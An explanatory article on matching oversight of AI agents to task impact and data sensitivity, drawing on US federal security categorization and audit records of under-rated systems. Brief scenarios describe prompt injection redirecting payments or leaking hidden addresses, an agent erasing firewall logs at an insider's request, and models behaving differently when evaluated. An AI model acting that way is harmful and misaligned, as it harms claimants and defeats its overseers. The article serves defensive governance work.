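# Matching the oversight of AI agents to task impact and data sensitivity

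## What does it mean to put AI agents in oversight tiers?

An oversight tier is a class of AI deployments that share the same minimum supervision. Any organisation that runs AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a goal over several steps, has to decide what each agent can access, which of its actions need a person's approval, what gets logged, and how far it may go alone. With tiers, the organisation sorts its agents into a few classes and sets the minimum oversight for each class, which is a middle course between deciding case by case and applying one rule to every agent.

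Two properties determine an agent's oversight tier. Task impact is the harm that would follow if the agent did its task wrongly or did something else. Data sensitivity is the harm that would follow if someone disclosed or altered the data the agent can access.

### Agents and deployments

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as memory, a computer interface or a web browser, and connecting these with software called "scaffolding". This lets the agent plan and pursue a goal with much less help from people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It defines one as an AI system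 with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

The two definitions are close enough for practical purposes. An agent's output can be an action, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to a person who may or may not act on it. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic adds that less supervision leaves an agent more room to misread what its user wanted.

A deployment is one agent set up for one purpose, with particular tools, data and permissions. One organisation may use the same model in dozens of deployments, and most of the difference in risk between them comes from the set-up. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, states that the privileges an organisation gives an agent directly determine how much risk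 it can introduce.

In one of their hypothetical cases, a company sets up an agent to install software patches and, to make that easy, lets it write almost anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and erases the logs because its permissions allow both. With no write access to those logs, the same model could have received the same request without destroying anything.

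In Anthropic's measurements too, differences in risk came largely from what customers had connected its models to and asked them to do. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that its models made for customers, and had Claude rate the risk of each from 1 (no consequences) to 10 (potentially substantial harm). Routine checks on whether a system was running averaged 1.1 and automatic meeting reminders 1.7, while retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4. The ratings are a model's estimates of isolated actions, so the decimals deserve little weight.

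### A benefits agency with three agents

Imagine a public agency that pays welfare benefits and runs three agents on the same model.

- Agent A drafts answers to common questions from public web pages. It runs unattended, but it cannot send what it writes.
- Agent B reads case files and writes summaries, which staff check. Some of the files hold the hidden addresses of people fleeing violence.
- Agent C changes claimants' bank details and releases payments.

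In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants an instruction in text that an agent will read. The model may be equally likely to follow the instruction whether Agent A reads it on a web page or Agent C reads it in a claimant's message. Agent A would probably leave a bad draft in a folder, while Agent C might send someone's rent money to a stranger.

Agent A looks safest, but the other two are harder to rank. Agent B cannot move money, and a member of staff reads everything it produces. But an address that reaches the wrong person cannot be made private again. A misdirected payment does real damage to someone living week to week, though the agency can usually pay again. These errors differ in reversibility, which is how easily and fully someone can undo the effect of an action.

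Both kinds of harm have happened in agencies without any AI agent involved. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions failed to test whether a printing application worked with the software that compiled papers for child maintenance appeals. The papers came out unredacted and exposed personal data on 16 people to third parties. Civil Service World's *Data breaches by DWP and others putting domestic-abuse victims' lives at risk* reports that in one case an address reached an ex-partner with a history of domestic violence. This accidental disclosure came from a fault in a routine clerical task, and writing summaries is also a routine clerical task.

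Agent C's job has a parallel at the US Social Security Administration (SSA). Until April 2025, staff on its national telephone line could change where a person's benefits went after asking the caller to confirm some personal details. The SSA's independent auditor, the Office of the Inspector General (SSA OIG), looked for cases in which bank details were changed by telephone, a benefit then failed to arrive, and the details were changed again. *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025) reports 3,109 beneficiaries with this sequence, counting only telephone changes from the last three months of 2023. A diverted payment would produce this sequence, though the sequence does not prove fraud in every case. A companion announcement, *SSA Beneficiaries Did Not Always Authorize Direct Deposit Changes by Telephone* (2025), says that staff had not always followed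 the policy for verifying callers. The task was therefore already dangerous when people did it, and an agent that took it over would face the same danger and could add new faults of its own.

### Four means of oversight

**Sandboxing** means running an agent in an environment that restricts the files, networks and systems it can reach. Agent A's sandbox might contain one folder for drafts and a browser that opens public pages, but give it no access to the email server or the case files.

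An **approval requirement** is a rule that a named person must agree before the agent takes a given action. Agent C could prepare a change of bank details, but the change would take effect only after a payments officer confirmed it. The six agencies want this approval for any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when approval is necessary.

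**Logging** means recording what the agent read and did. If the benefits agency records every case file that Agent B opens and every summary it writes, an investigator can work out after a leak which summary contained the address. The six agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, for the reason shown in the patching agent example.

An **autonomy limit** caps what an agent may do without a person. Agent C might stop after releasing 50 payments in an hour and wait for someone to restart it. Other limits apply to spending, running time or the tools an agent may use.

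These oversight methods differ in how much effort they take and when they work. A sandbox or a limit takes effort to set up, but then it holds whether or not anyone is watching. Approval takes a person's time for every action it covers. A log doesn't prevent anything by itself and is useful only if someone reads it in time to act.

A tier combines the four at a given strength. A simple scheme has Tier 1 (light), Tier 2 (medium), Tier 3 (strict) and, above them, "not permitted". In Tier 1, an agent might work alone inside its sandbox while staff review a sample of its log each month. In Tier 3, a person might have to approve every action with consequences outside the sandbox. The top level is for deployments that the organisation will not run under any of its standard arrangements. A version of Agent C that could also erase the record of its own payments could reasonably go here. Each tier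 sets the minimum oversight, and a cautious team can always add more.

### The case for tiers

Organisations that deploy agents to save labour tend to be short of staff who can review the agents' work carefully. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that always keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them work without a person only where the agency had a sound risk management framework and closely watched networks. These controls would take the place of human review. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, still favoured humans in the loop. The two positions are compatible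 if people review the actions where review matters most, which requires a way to identify those actions.

In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, which gives a rough idea of how much attention a uniform rule would waste. A person who had to approve every call would click through about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one, and would be unlikely to still be reading closely when it arrived. The sample covers only one provider between late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. A benefits agency should expect a different ratio, with probably a much higher share of irreversible actions for Agent C.

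By default, oversight also seems to be less common on harder tasks. In the same data, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, against 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Complexity is not the same as potential harm, so these figures don't show that dangerous tasks get less supervision. They do suggest that convenience strongly influences which tasks people supervise unless someone decides otherwise.

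A uniform rule can also be too strict for some agents and too lax for others. If the benefits agency required approval for every action, its officers would spend time approving drafts that Agent A could not have sent anyway. If it relaxed the rule until Agent A ran smoothly, Agent C would make payments unsupervised. The six agencies recommend something close to a uniform rule, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The September edition of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) contained the same advice. Read strictly, it would permit Agent A and forbid the other two. Yet the agencies also recommend safeguards for high-stakes actions and tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks, and those organisations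 need more than a rule that only permits or forbids.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) states that the evidence and oversight required should grow with the risk of the deployment. This principle is not very controversial, and working schemes already exist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, scores an organisation's own agents on twelve dimensions, including data sensitivity and the agent's level of autonomy, and derives a risk tier from the scores.

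Setting minimum oversight for each tier, and adding to it where an agent needs more, seems better than designing oversight for each deployment from scratch, provided that agents are put in the right tier. Designing from scratch takes expertise that most teams lack, and it leaves nobody able to compare one team's decisions with another's. Tiers can be criticized as crude, since agents B and C might land in the same tier even though B needs strict limits on where its data can go and C needs a second person to check each payment.

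### Judging harm in advance

That proviso is the basic difficulty, because someone has to estimate the harm before it happens, and the people who know a deployment best often want it running.

A dispute over US federal hiring illustrates the pressure, although it concerns AI tools in general rather than agents. Federal policy classes uses of AI that could affect people's rights or safety as "high-impact" and requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring for adverse effects. The use of AI in federal employment decisions is presumed high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which wants more AI in hiring, advised agencies that several common uses, including the evaluation of applicants, are generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more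 AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review is what justifies the decision.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool which summarises candidates and recommends some of them will pretty clearly affect who gets hired, yet is now exempt from the safeguards. OPM has a point too. Its chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, and needless strictness has drawbacks. But the argument is somewhat circular, because the tool gets lighter oversight on the assumption that a person will review its work carefully, and stricter oversight would help to establish whether the person does. The manager of Agent B could argue in the same way that the agent belongs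 in a low tier because staff check the summaries.

Agents make the estimate even harder. The six agencies warn that unpredictable behaviour makes an agent's risks difficult to assess fully before deployment, and that some models behave differently when under evaluation. Deployments also change after the assessment. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow, one that would have received a low rating on its own. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

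### Why the evidence comes from US federal agencies

Since the mid-2000s, US federal agencies have rated their information systems by the harm a security failure could do, a step known as security categorization. Their auditors have publicly documented how it goes wrong, and the newer schemes for agents do not yet have a comparable record. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also adapting the federal catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents, in a project now named *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, so the old method and its habits are likely to carry over.

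Until October 2026 the project's name referred to "AI Systems". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in documents other than statutes. As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the new term covers whatever the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence. The technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but a federal rule about "SI agents" is a rule about ordinary AI agents, so "AI" can refer to both. Federal websites still mix the two terms, and NIST has not changed its earlier publications.

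## How do US agencies turn an impact rating into security controls?

After security categorization, a federal agency looks up the standard set of safeguards, called "controls", for the system's rating and adjusts the set to fit the system. Controls range from password rules to locks on server-room doors. A senior official then decides whether the system may run. The method predates AI agents but covers them, because an agent that works for a federal agency is part of a federal information system.

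### The legal duty

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), which Congress updated in 2014, requires each agency to run a security programme for all its information and systems, including those that contractors run for it. Congress also told NIST to write standards for sorting systems by risk and to set minimum requirements for each class.

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, defines the ratings. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, links the ratings to controls and covers 17 areas, such as access control and incident response. FISMA has no provision for waivers, so an agency cannot exempt a system from the rules, though it has a lot of freedom in how it applies them. National security systems, such as those for intelligence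 work and weapons, follow separate rules. NIST has published no later version of FIPS 199, and agencies still use the definitions from February 2004.

### Rating three kinds of failure

A system gets one rating for each of three security objectives. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorized disclosure of information. A loss of integrity is its unauthorized modification or destruction. A loss of availability is a disruption of access to the information or the system. Together the ratings form the system's security category (SC):

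SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

Each impact is low, moderate or high. NIST illustrates the levels by their effects on the agency and on individuals:

| Impact | Overall effect | Agency's work | Financial loss | Harm to individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Limited | Primary functions continue, noticeably less effectively | Minor | Minor |
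| Moderate | Serious | Primary functions continue, significantly less effectively | Significant | Significant, but no death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | One or more primary functions stop | Major | Severe or catastrophic, involving death or life-threatening injury |

The financial terms have no dollar amounts, so two careful officials could rate the same loss differently. The line between moderate and high is clearest for harm to people, where it depends on whether lives are in danger.

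When officials assign an impact rating, they judge how bad an event such as a disclosure would be, without considering how likely it is or, in general, the safeguards that would limit the damage. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (2008), or SP 800-60, sets out this approach in its guidance on applying FIPS 199.

Agent B's manager might argue for a lower impact rating because staff check its summaries. The federal method doesn't count staff review in the rating because review is a control. The agency can take credit for it later, when it chooses controls. For AI in hiring, however, OPM used the expected review to decide the rating.

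### Working out a system's category

SP 800-60 has four steps. In the first, the officials responsible for a programme and its data list every type of information the system takes in, stores, processes or produces. NIST supplies a catalogue of roughly 175 types, from unemployment compensation to help desk services, and agencies add their own where no listed type fits.

The system's security officer then looks up a provisional rating for each type. In the second volume of the guide, NIST rates customer service information low on all three objectives, since most of it is already public. It rates information on sales of federal assets moderate on integrity and low on the other two, because false financial data could lead people to make seriously damaging decisions. The entries also give reasons to depart from the provisional rating. For example, the confidentiality rating for customer service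 information can rise to moderate if the records include personal data that customers supplied.

Next, senior security staff join the owners to adjust the ratings for context, and they must record their reasons. For example, contract information may be rated moderate while the contract runs and low once it ends. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft of the next edition, gives the example of an organisation that holds three lists with the same fields, such as name, address and phone number. The lists cover newsletter subscribers, people who have applied for retirement benefits, and undercover law enforcement officers. The impact of a leak would differ greatly between the lists, though they would look identical in a catalogue of data fields. Comments on the draft closed in March 2024, and NIST has not listed a fuller draft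 since.

Finally, the officials combine the types into one category for the whole system, which they may set higher than any individual type would suggest. Aggregation is a common reason, because harmless items can become sensitive in bulk or in combination, as an account number does next to its owner's name. Connections to other systems are another reason, since access information for a low-impact system needs a higher rating if it also gives access to something more sensitive. An agent's rating therefore has to account for its credentials. If Agent A's account could open case files, Agent A would no longer be rated low, even if nobody had ever asked it to open one.

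NIST wants senior leaders involved in this process because an agency can waste money on protection by rating a system too high or expose its operations by rating it too low.

In FIPS 199, NIST recognised that running programs also need protection and could have their own ratings, but for simplicity it assumed that the information on a system already represents the worst case. This simplification matters more for AI agents, which are running programs much of whose danger lies in what they do. The federal rating captures that danger only through the information that the agent could expose, alter or make unavailable.

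Suppose Agent C misreads a message and uses permissions it properly holds to change the wrong person's bank details. Whether this is an "unauthorized" modification is debatable. FISMA's definition of integrity refers to "improper" modification, which fits better. A sensible agency would count the error as a loss of integrity, but the word "unauthorized" could allow another agency to ignore it.

### Ratings for the three agents

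If the benefits agency treats each agent, with its tools and data, as a separate system, it could reasonably reach these ratings:

| Agent | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: drafts answers from public pages | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| B: summarises case files | High | Low | Low | High |
| C: changes bank details and releases payments | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |

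Agent A handles only public information, so disclosure would do practically no harm. NIST allows a confidentiality rating of "not applicable" for a type of information but not for a whole system, because every system has passwords and settings to protect. Agent A's confidentiality rating is therefore low. A corrupted or late draft would be a nuisance.

Personal data generally rates moderate for confidentiality. Agent B rates high because an abuser who learned a hidden address could kill someone. Its low integrity rating is more doubtful because it depends on staff deciding claims from the case files, which the agent cannot alter, and using the summaries only to find material in those files. If staff rely on the summaries instead, a false one could deprive someone of a benefit, and a moderate rating would be easier to defend.

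For Agent C, a leak of bank details or a few days without payments would do significant harm to claimants, which suggests a moderate rating for both confidentiality and availability. Integrity justifies a high rating because Agent C can change any claimant's details, and a mass diversion of payments could be a major financial loss and stop the agency from doing its main job. A single misdirected payment might only justify a moderate rating.

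These results depend on how the agency defines a system's boundary, which NIST leaves to agency policy. If the three agents counted as one system, all of them, including Agent A, would be at the High level.

### The high water mark

The overall level in the table comes from the high water mark, the FIPS 200 rule that a system's level is the highest of its three ratings. Each rating is itself the highest value among the system's information types. A few hidden addresses among thousands of routine files are therefore enough to make Agent B high on confidentiality, and so High overall.

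The rule discards a lot of information, so systems with very different problems, such as Agents B and C, can both be rated High and start from the same baseline. Three objectives with three possible ratings each give 27 combinations, of which one is Low overall, seven are Moderate and 19 are High. Real systems are not spread evenly over the combinations, so this does not mean that most systems are High.

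NIST justifies the rule on the grounds that the objectives depend on each other, so a compromise of one usually affects the others. For instance, a thief who reads an administrator's password can then change records or shut the system down. This argument is good for ordinary systems but weaker for an agent with narrow permissions. An attacker who took full control of Agent B could read every case file and write false summaries, but could not redirect a payment.

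The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets the rules for intelligence and military systems, kept each system's three ratings separate in its instruction on categorization (CNSS, 2014) instead of adopting the high water mark. Officials selected controls for each objective at that objective's own level. Agent B would get strict protection against leaks and lighter protection for accuracy and uptime, while Agent C would get its strictest protection against tampering. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) replaced the 2014 text and sets minimum standards that departments may exceed.

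Separate ratings preserve the difference between the two agents, but they create 27 categories to manage instead of three. The practical benefit is also limited, because many controls, such as managing user accounts, serve all three objectives.

### What the baselines contain

A baseline is the standard starting set of controls for an impact level. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53B, defines one each for Low, Moderate and High, using controls from a larger catalogue, SP 800-53. The totals usually quoted for the current revision are 149 for Low, 287 for Moderate and 370 for High, including "enhancements", which are additions that strengthen a basic control.

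Account management is a typical example of how the baselines build up. The Low baseline has only the basic control. Moderate adds six enhancements, which include disabling accounts and logging out inactive users. High adds two more, which set conditions for using an account and require monitoring for atypical use. That monitoring would suit Agent C, since someone should check a sudden run of bank changes at three in the morning.

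Yet even the High baseline omits controls that Agents B and C need. For Agent C, it omits dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an action. For Agent B, it omits a restriction on access to specific types of information, which could keep the hidden addresses from the agent altogether. It also omits human review of information flows, another option for Agent B. The catalogue contains all three controls, but no baseline includes them, so an agency gets them only if it chooses to add them.

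The baselines also rest on assumptions about threats. NIST warns that they do not address insider threats or skilled attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time, and that agencies facing either will probably need more controls. An unchanged baseline may therefore not protect an organisation against an insider like the one in the patching agent example.

Separately, NIST provides a privacy baseline for systems that process personal data, whatever their impact level. Agents B and C would both need it.

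### Tailoring

FIPS 200 obliges agencies to start from the right baseline and permits them to tailor it, which means adjusting it to one system with the reasons on record. Cost and schedule can play a part. But NIST does not let agencies remove controls arbitrarily or drop those that the law requires, and they must account for every control in the baseline. Tailoring includes six operations:

- Designating common controls, which several systems share. The benefits agency could run one login service for all three agents, and their owners would not have to build their own.
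- Scoping, which removes or reduces controls that do not fit. Rules for wireless networks are irrelevant to a system that has no wireless connection.
- Choosing compensating controls, which give comparable protection where a baseline control is impractical. A small office that cannot divide a task between two people might audit the work more often. The agency has to explain why it could not use the original control, and accept any risk that remains.
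- Setting parameters. Many controls contain blanks, such as how long a user may be inactive before the system logs them out. A cap on Agent C's payments per hour would be a similar kind of setting.
- Supplementing the baseline with more controls. This is where the agency would add dual authorization for Agent C and restrict the types of information that Agent B can access.
- Adding detail on implementation. Dual authorization is a general requirement, so the agency would have to specify which changes need a second approval and which officers may give it.

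One of the scoping rules partly reverses the high water mark. An agency may reduce a control that supports only one or two of the three objectives if the system's original rating for those objectives was lower than its overall level. The agency must support the reduction with a risk assessment and must not weaken the protection of security-relevant information.

NIST lists 56 controls as candidates for reduction, of which 10 support only confidentiality, 7 only integrity and 39 only availability. Agent B could have up to 46 of them reduced to the Low baseline, mostly controls such as those for backup sites, emergency power and recovery plans. Agent C would keep the integrity controls at the High level and could reduce the others to Moderate. These reductions would make the two agents' controls differ more, but they affect at most 56 controls out of several hundred. They also depend on someone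 having rated all three objectives carefully, and officials have little reason to argue over Agent B's integrity rating once its confidentiality rating has made the agent High overall.

Some of these reductions would be unwise for an agent. Input validation, which includes checks to stop a program from treating data as commands, is on the integrity-only list and absent from the Low baseline, so Agent B's owner could propose dropping it. But a hidden instruction in a case file might cause Agent B to copy an address into a summary for the wrong reader, which would breach confidentiality. Input checks are an imperfect defence against prompt injection, but Agent B would be more vulnerable without them. Whoever writes the risk assessment should catch this if they understand how agents fail.

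### Overlays and the plans for AI agents

Instead of tailoring a baseline from scratch for each of dozens of similar AI agents, an agency could use an overlay, which is a ready-made tailoring for a whole class of systems. According to NIST's *Overlay Overview*, an overlay can be a complete set of controls, enhancements and parameter values, and developing one helps organisations with the same needs agree on a starting point.

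The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, publishes an overlay for "high value assets", the information and systems most critical to an agency's mission. This label is separate from the impact level, so an agency can use it to give a few critical systems more protection than others at the same level.

NIST's planned overlays for single agents and groups of agents would serve the same purpose, but agencies have little to use yet. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced a concept paper for the project in August 2025. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026 and changed the acronym from COSAiS to COSIS, both agent overlays were still proposals. The only outline on the page was a January 2026 discussion draft on predictive AI.

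NIST plans to build the overlays around the same three objectives, so they will probably improve how agencies choose controls for agents more than how they rate impact. Until the overlays are available, an agency that deploys an agent has to tailor the controls itself.

### The official who accepts the risk

After the agency puts the controls in place and assesses whether they work, a senior official, called the authorizing official, decides whether the system may operate. To approve it, the official must formally accept the remaining risk to the agency's operations and assets and to individuals. The official can refuse if the risk is too high. For Agent C, much of the accepted risk would fall on claimants, who have no say in the decision.

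Assessors have traditionally passed or failed controls one at a time. NIST encourages agencies to consider instead whether groups of controls together provide a protection the agency needs, because one failed control may not matter much if others make up for it. In Agent C's case, the official would want to know whether the login checks, the second approval and the logs together keep payments going to the right people. Even if 369 other controls passed, payments could still go to the wrong people if the payments officers approved every change without checking it.

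In SP 800-60, NIST tells agencies to revisit a system's impact rating after authorization, at least every three years or when the system or the work it supports changes significantly. For an AI agent, a new tool or broader permissions could be a significant change.

### New labels for cloud services

Many agents depend on a model that runs on a commercial cloud service. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, long classed its certifications as Low, Moderate or High. Its Consolidated Rules for 2026 replaced these levels with Classes A to D.

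A cloud service is only one component of an agency's system, and FIPS 200 requires the agency to determine the impact level of that system itself. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, however, the old vocabulary led far too many people inside and outside government to believe that a "FedRAMP authorization" accepted the risk for the entire federal government. Different names for the two ratings make people less likely to mistake the provider's certification for the agency's own decision. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" for the same reason.

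The new rules took effect on 4 July 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications under its older process, Rev5, on 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will remain active until at least 31 December 2028. The benefits agency could run all three of its agents on one certified service with a single class, but it would still have to rate Agent A as Low and the other two as High.

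## Why do systems end up in too low a tier?

Under-categorization means placing a system in a lower tier than its potential harm warrants. Some causes are routine, such as an incomplete form or a backlog of systems waiting for a rating. The official who rates a system also often has to find the money for the controls that the rating requires, and this cause is harder to remove.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, has a long public record of placing systems in too low a tier. NIST published its rating standard in 2004, but the FAA took no steps to rate any of its air traffic control systems High until 2017.

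### Thirteen years without a High rating

The FAA belongs to the Department of Transportation, whose independent auditor is its inspector general (DOT OIG). DOT OIG's *Information Security Program* (October 2006) reports that 6 of 14 systems sampled across the department were rated too low, and that their owners had not properly followed NIST's guidance. The auditors also objected to the Moderate ratings of the systems that direct air traffic and track shipments of hazardous materials.

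DOT OIG's *Information Security Program* (2007) covers nearly 100 air traffic control systems, for jobs such as surveillance, landing, communications and flight plans. None had a High rating, even though NIST had used air traffic control as an example of a high-impact system. The FAA rated 19 other systems High, but most were administrative, such as its procurement system and several office networks.

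FAA managers agreed that air traffic control as a whole would deserve a High rating. But they rated each system individually, and argued that the systems overlapped so much that losing one would not have a severe impact.

Rating a system lower because it has a good substitute has some merit, since FIPS 199 is concerned with how bad the loss of that particular system would be. But a substitute is a safeguard, and officials are generally supposed to ignore safeguards when they rate impact. Substitutes also help mainly with availability. A second radar feed is useful when the first fails, but less so when an intruder has altered flight plans that several systems share. And if every owner assumes that all the other systems will keep working, no system gets a High rating, even though everyone agrees that the service they provide together is High.

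DOT OIG replied that assessors must consider the national impact of a failure as well as its impact on one system or organisation. But the auditors went too far in wanting a High rating for any system that operates nationally and whose failure would have "a negative impact". A negative impact can be small, and FIPS 199 reserves High for severe or catastrophic harm.

But other evidence mostly supports the auditors. A cyber incident had already forced the FAA to shut down part of its air traffic control systems in fiscal year 2006. In late 2007 the FAA lost its Memphis control centre for three hours, which caused more than 500 flight delays and cancellations, according to DOT OIG's *Review of FAA's Progress in Enhancing Air Traffic Control Systems Security* (2009). The auditors also found that 60 of the 137 long-range radars serving such centres each sent data to only one facility.

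Memphis was a whole facility, so its loss doesn't quite refute an argument about single systems. A 2023 outage comes closer to refuting it. The failure of one ageing system led to a shutdown of the national airspace, according to *Air Traffic Control* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

In October 2007 the department and the FAA agreed to review the air traffic systems one by one, as a priority for the coming year. A year later, DOT OIG's *Audit of Information Security Program* (2008) still described the FAA's method of categorising risk as inadequate.

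In August 2017, the FAA told programme managers in its Air Traffic Organization that it was moving 61 of their systems from Low or Moderate to High. Many system owners appealed in January 2018 to a board that the FAA had convened. According to DOT OIG's *Audit Initiated of FAA's System Security Re-Categorizations*, 50 of the 61 systems ended up High.

DOT OIG then audited the new ratings and stated in its public summary that many of the systems provided safety-critical services and that their failure would have a high impact on the FAA's mission, although the FAA had rated all of them Low or Moderate. According to HSToday's *OIG*, a summary of a later audit, the number of re-rated systems was 45 by the time the auditors reported in August 2021. The public summaries don't explain the drop from 50 to 45, and HSToday notes that much of the 2021 report is redacted for security. The FAA may have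 retired or merged some systems.

Even 45 may be too few. After the 2023 shutdown, the FAA assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems. GAO reports that 105 were unsustainable or potentially unsustainable, and 58 of those had critical effects on the safety and efficiency of the airspace. "Critical" in that assessment is a different test from High in FIPS 199, and the two lists may divide the systems differently. But the gap is large enough to justify reviewing the systems still below High.

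### Who pays for a higher rating

NIST's current High baseline has 83 more controls and enhancements than its Moderate baseline. Many of these may require only a change of settings on a modern office network, but they can require a rebuild of an old air traffic system. FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds* reports that the FAA blamed its missing High controls on limited funding, technical constraints and operational complexity. The agency said many existing systems would need significant modification or replacement, with cost overruns and delays.

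These costs might explain why the FAA rated its procurement system higher than its radar systems in 2007. A High rating probably costs much less to maintain on ordinary business software than on radar systems. The owners who appealed in 2018 probably wanted to avoid the cost. DOT OIG's announcement doesn't give their reasons, but the inference is fairly safe given what the FAA later said about the controls.

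A high rating burdens the system's owner soon and with certainty, while the harm from too low a rating falls mostly on passengers and airlines, perhaps years later and perhaps never. This difference can influence even a conscientious owner, because when a rating could go either way, it's easy to believe the lower one is right.

DOT OIG wrote in 2008 that the department's chief information officer had limited influence over its component agencies. DOT OIG expected the agencies to keep neglecting departmental policy unless they faced consequences from management or in their budgets.

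Owners of AI agents could easily reuse the FAA's argument. Suppose the benefits agency splits Agent C, which changes bank details and releases payments, into ten identical agents, one per region. Each agent's manager could say that it handles only a tenth of the payments and that the other nine could take over its work. All ten might then get a Moderate rating, although Agent C deserved a High one. But the ten agents would run on the same model with the same instructions, so a malicious message that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

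### Bad forms, missing records and old ratings

Problems at the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) began because the agency did not know which systems it had. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Information System Inventory* (2016) found that 47 of the 67 systems in the agency's master inventory had no security rating recorded. When the auditor asked each part of the agency to list its own systems, they named 142. The auditor did not verify every reply, and some of the extra systems may not have belonged in the inventory. The inventory listed even the agency's main network as Low, although the office responsible for it reported its rating as Moderate.

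NARA's spreadsheet for rating systems left out some of the information types in NIST's catalogue, so an owner whose data didn't match anything on it had to guess or pick the nearest type. Owners could therefore get a rating wrong even if they weren't trying to save money. Some owners didn't use the federal method at all, and several of them told the auditor they had used their best judgment. These errors could also have made ratings too high. The auditor showed that NARA's ratings were unreliable, but did not rate the systems again to find out how many were too low.

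The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, had a much better process. TVA OIG's *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019) describes it as clearly documented and well understood by the cyber security staff. Each system's owner, the people responsible for its data and a cyber security liaison met to agree on a rating, and the owner signed it.

The auditors nevertheless found gaps in the records. NIST wants agencies to consider several factors beyond the individual types of information, including the aggregation of harmless data and connections to other systems. TVA staff said they considered these factors, but the auditors could not confirm this because the records mentioned none of them except some connections between systems. The auditors looked at ten systems related to critical infrastructure and found proper documentation of connections for only four.

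The danger from an AI agent often comes from aggregation and connections between systems. An agent that can search a staff directory, a shared calendar and a travel booking system might be able to work out when a particular official's house will be empty. Each system's owner could have had good reason to rate it Low, and nobody would have asked them about the combination.

TVA also had trouble keeping ratings current. The auditors checked rating documents for 37 systems and could not confirm that TVA had reviewed five of them within the three years NIST recommends. TVA had postponed three of those reviews because it considered the systems low-risk. Postponing them is sensible if the Low ratings are right, but it means that a system wrongly rated Low will be among the last to be reviewed again. Three years is far too long for agents in any case, because they can gain new tools in an afternoon.

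Another 75 websites, 19 systems related to private information and 46 components of larger systems had no rating, which TVA staff attributed to a backlog. An unrated agent may get less oversight than one with a low rating, because no one is required to give it any minimum level.

### How common is under-rating?

Nobody knows how often systems across the government are rated too low. Of these three agencies, only the Department of Transportation had auditors who counted ratings that were definitely too low, and they found six among 14 systems (43%). Even if they had picked those systems at random, the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds, and that range would apply only to one department in 2006.

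Auditors tend to look where they expect errors or where errors would matter most. TVA's auditors chose their subject because ratings might be incorrect, and DOT OIG chose the FAA's new ratings because they matter for travellers' safety. An unnecessarily high rating wastes money, but the waste is easy to miss and less likely to prompt an audit. The cases are therefore good evidence of how under-rating happens, but they can't be used to estimate how many systems or AI agents are in the wrong tier.

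### The federal test for high-impact AI

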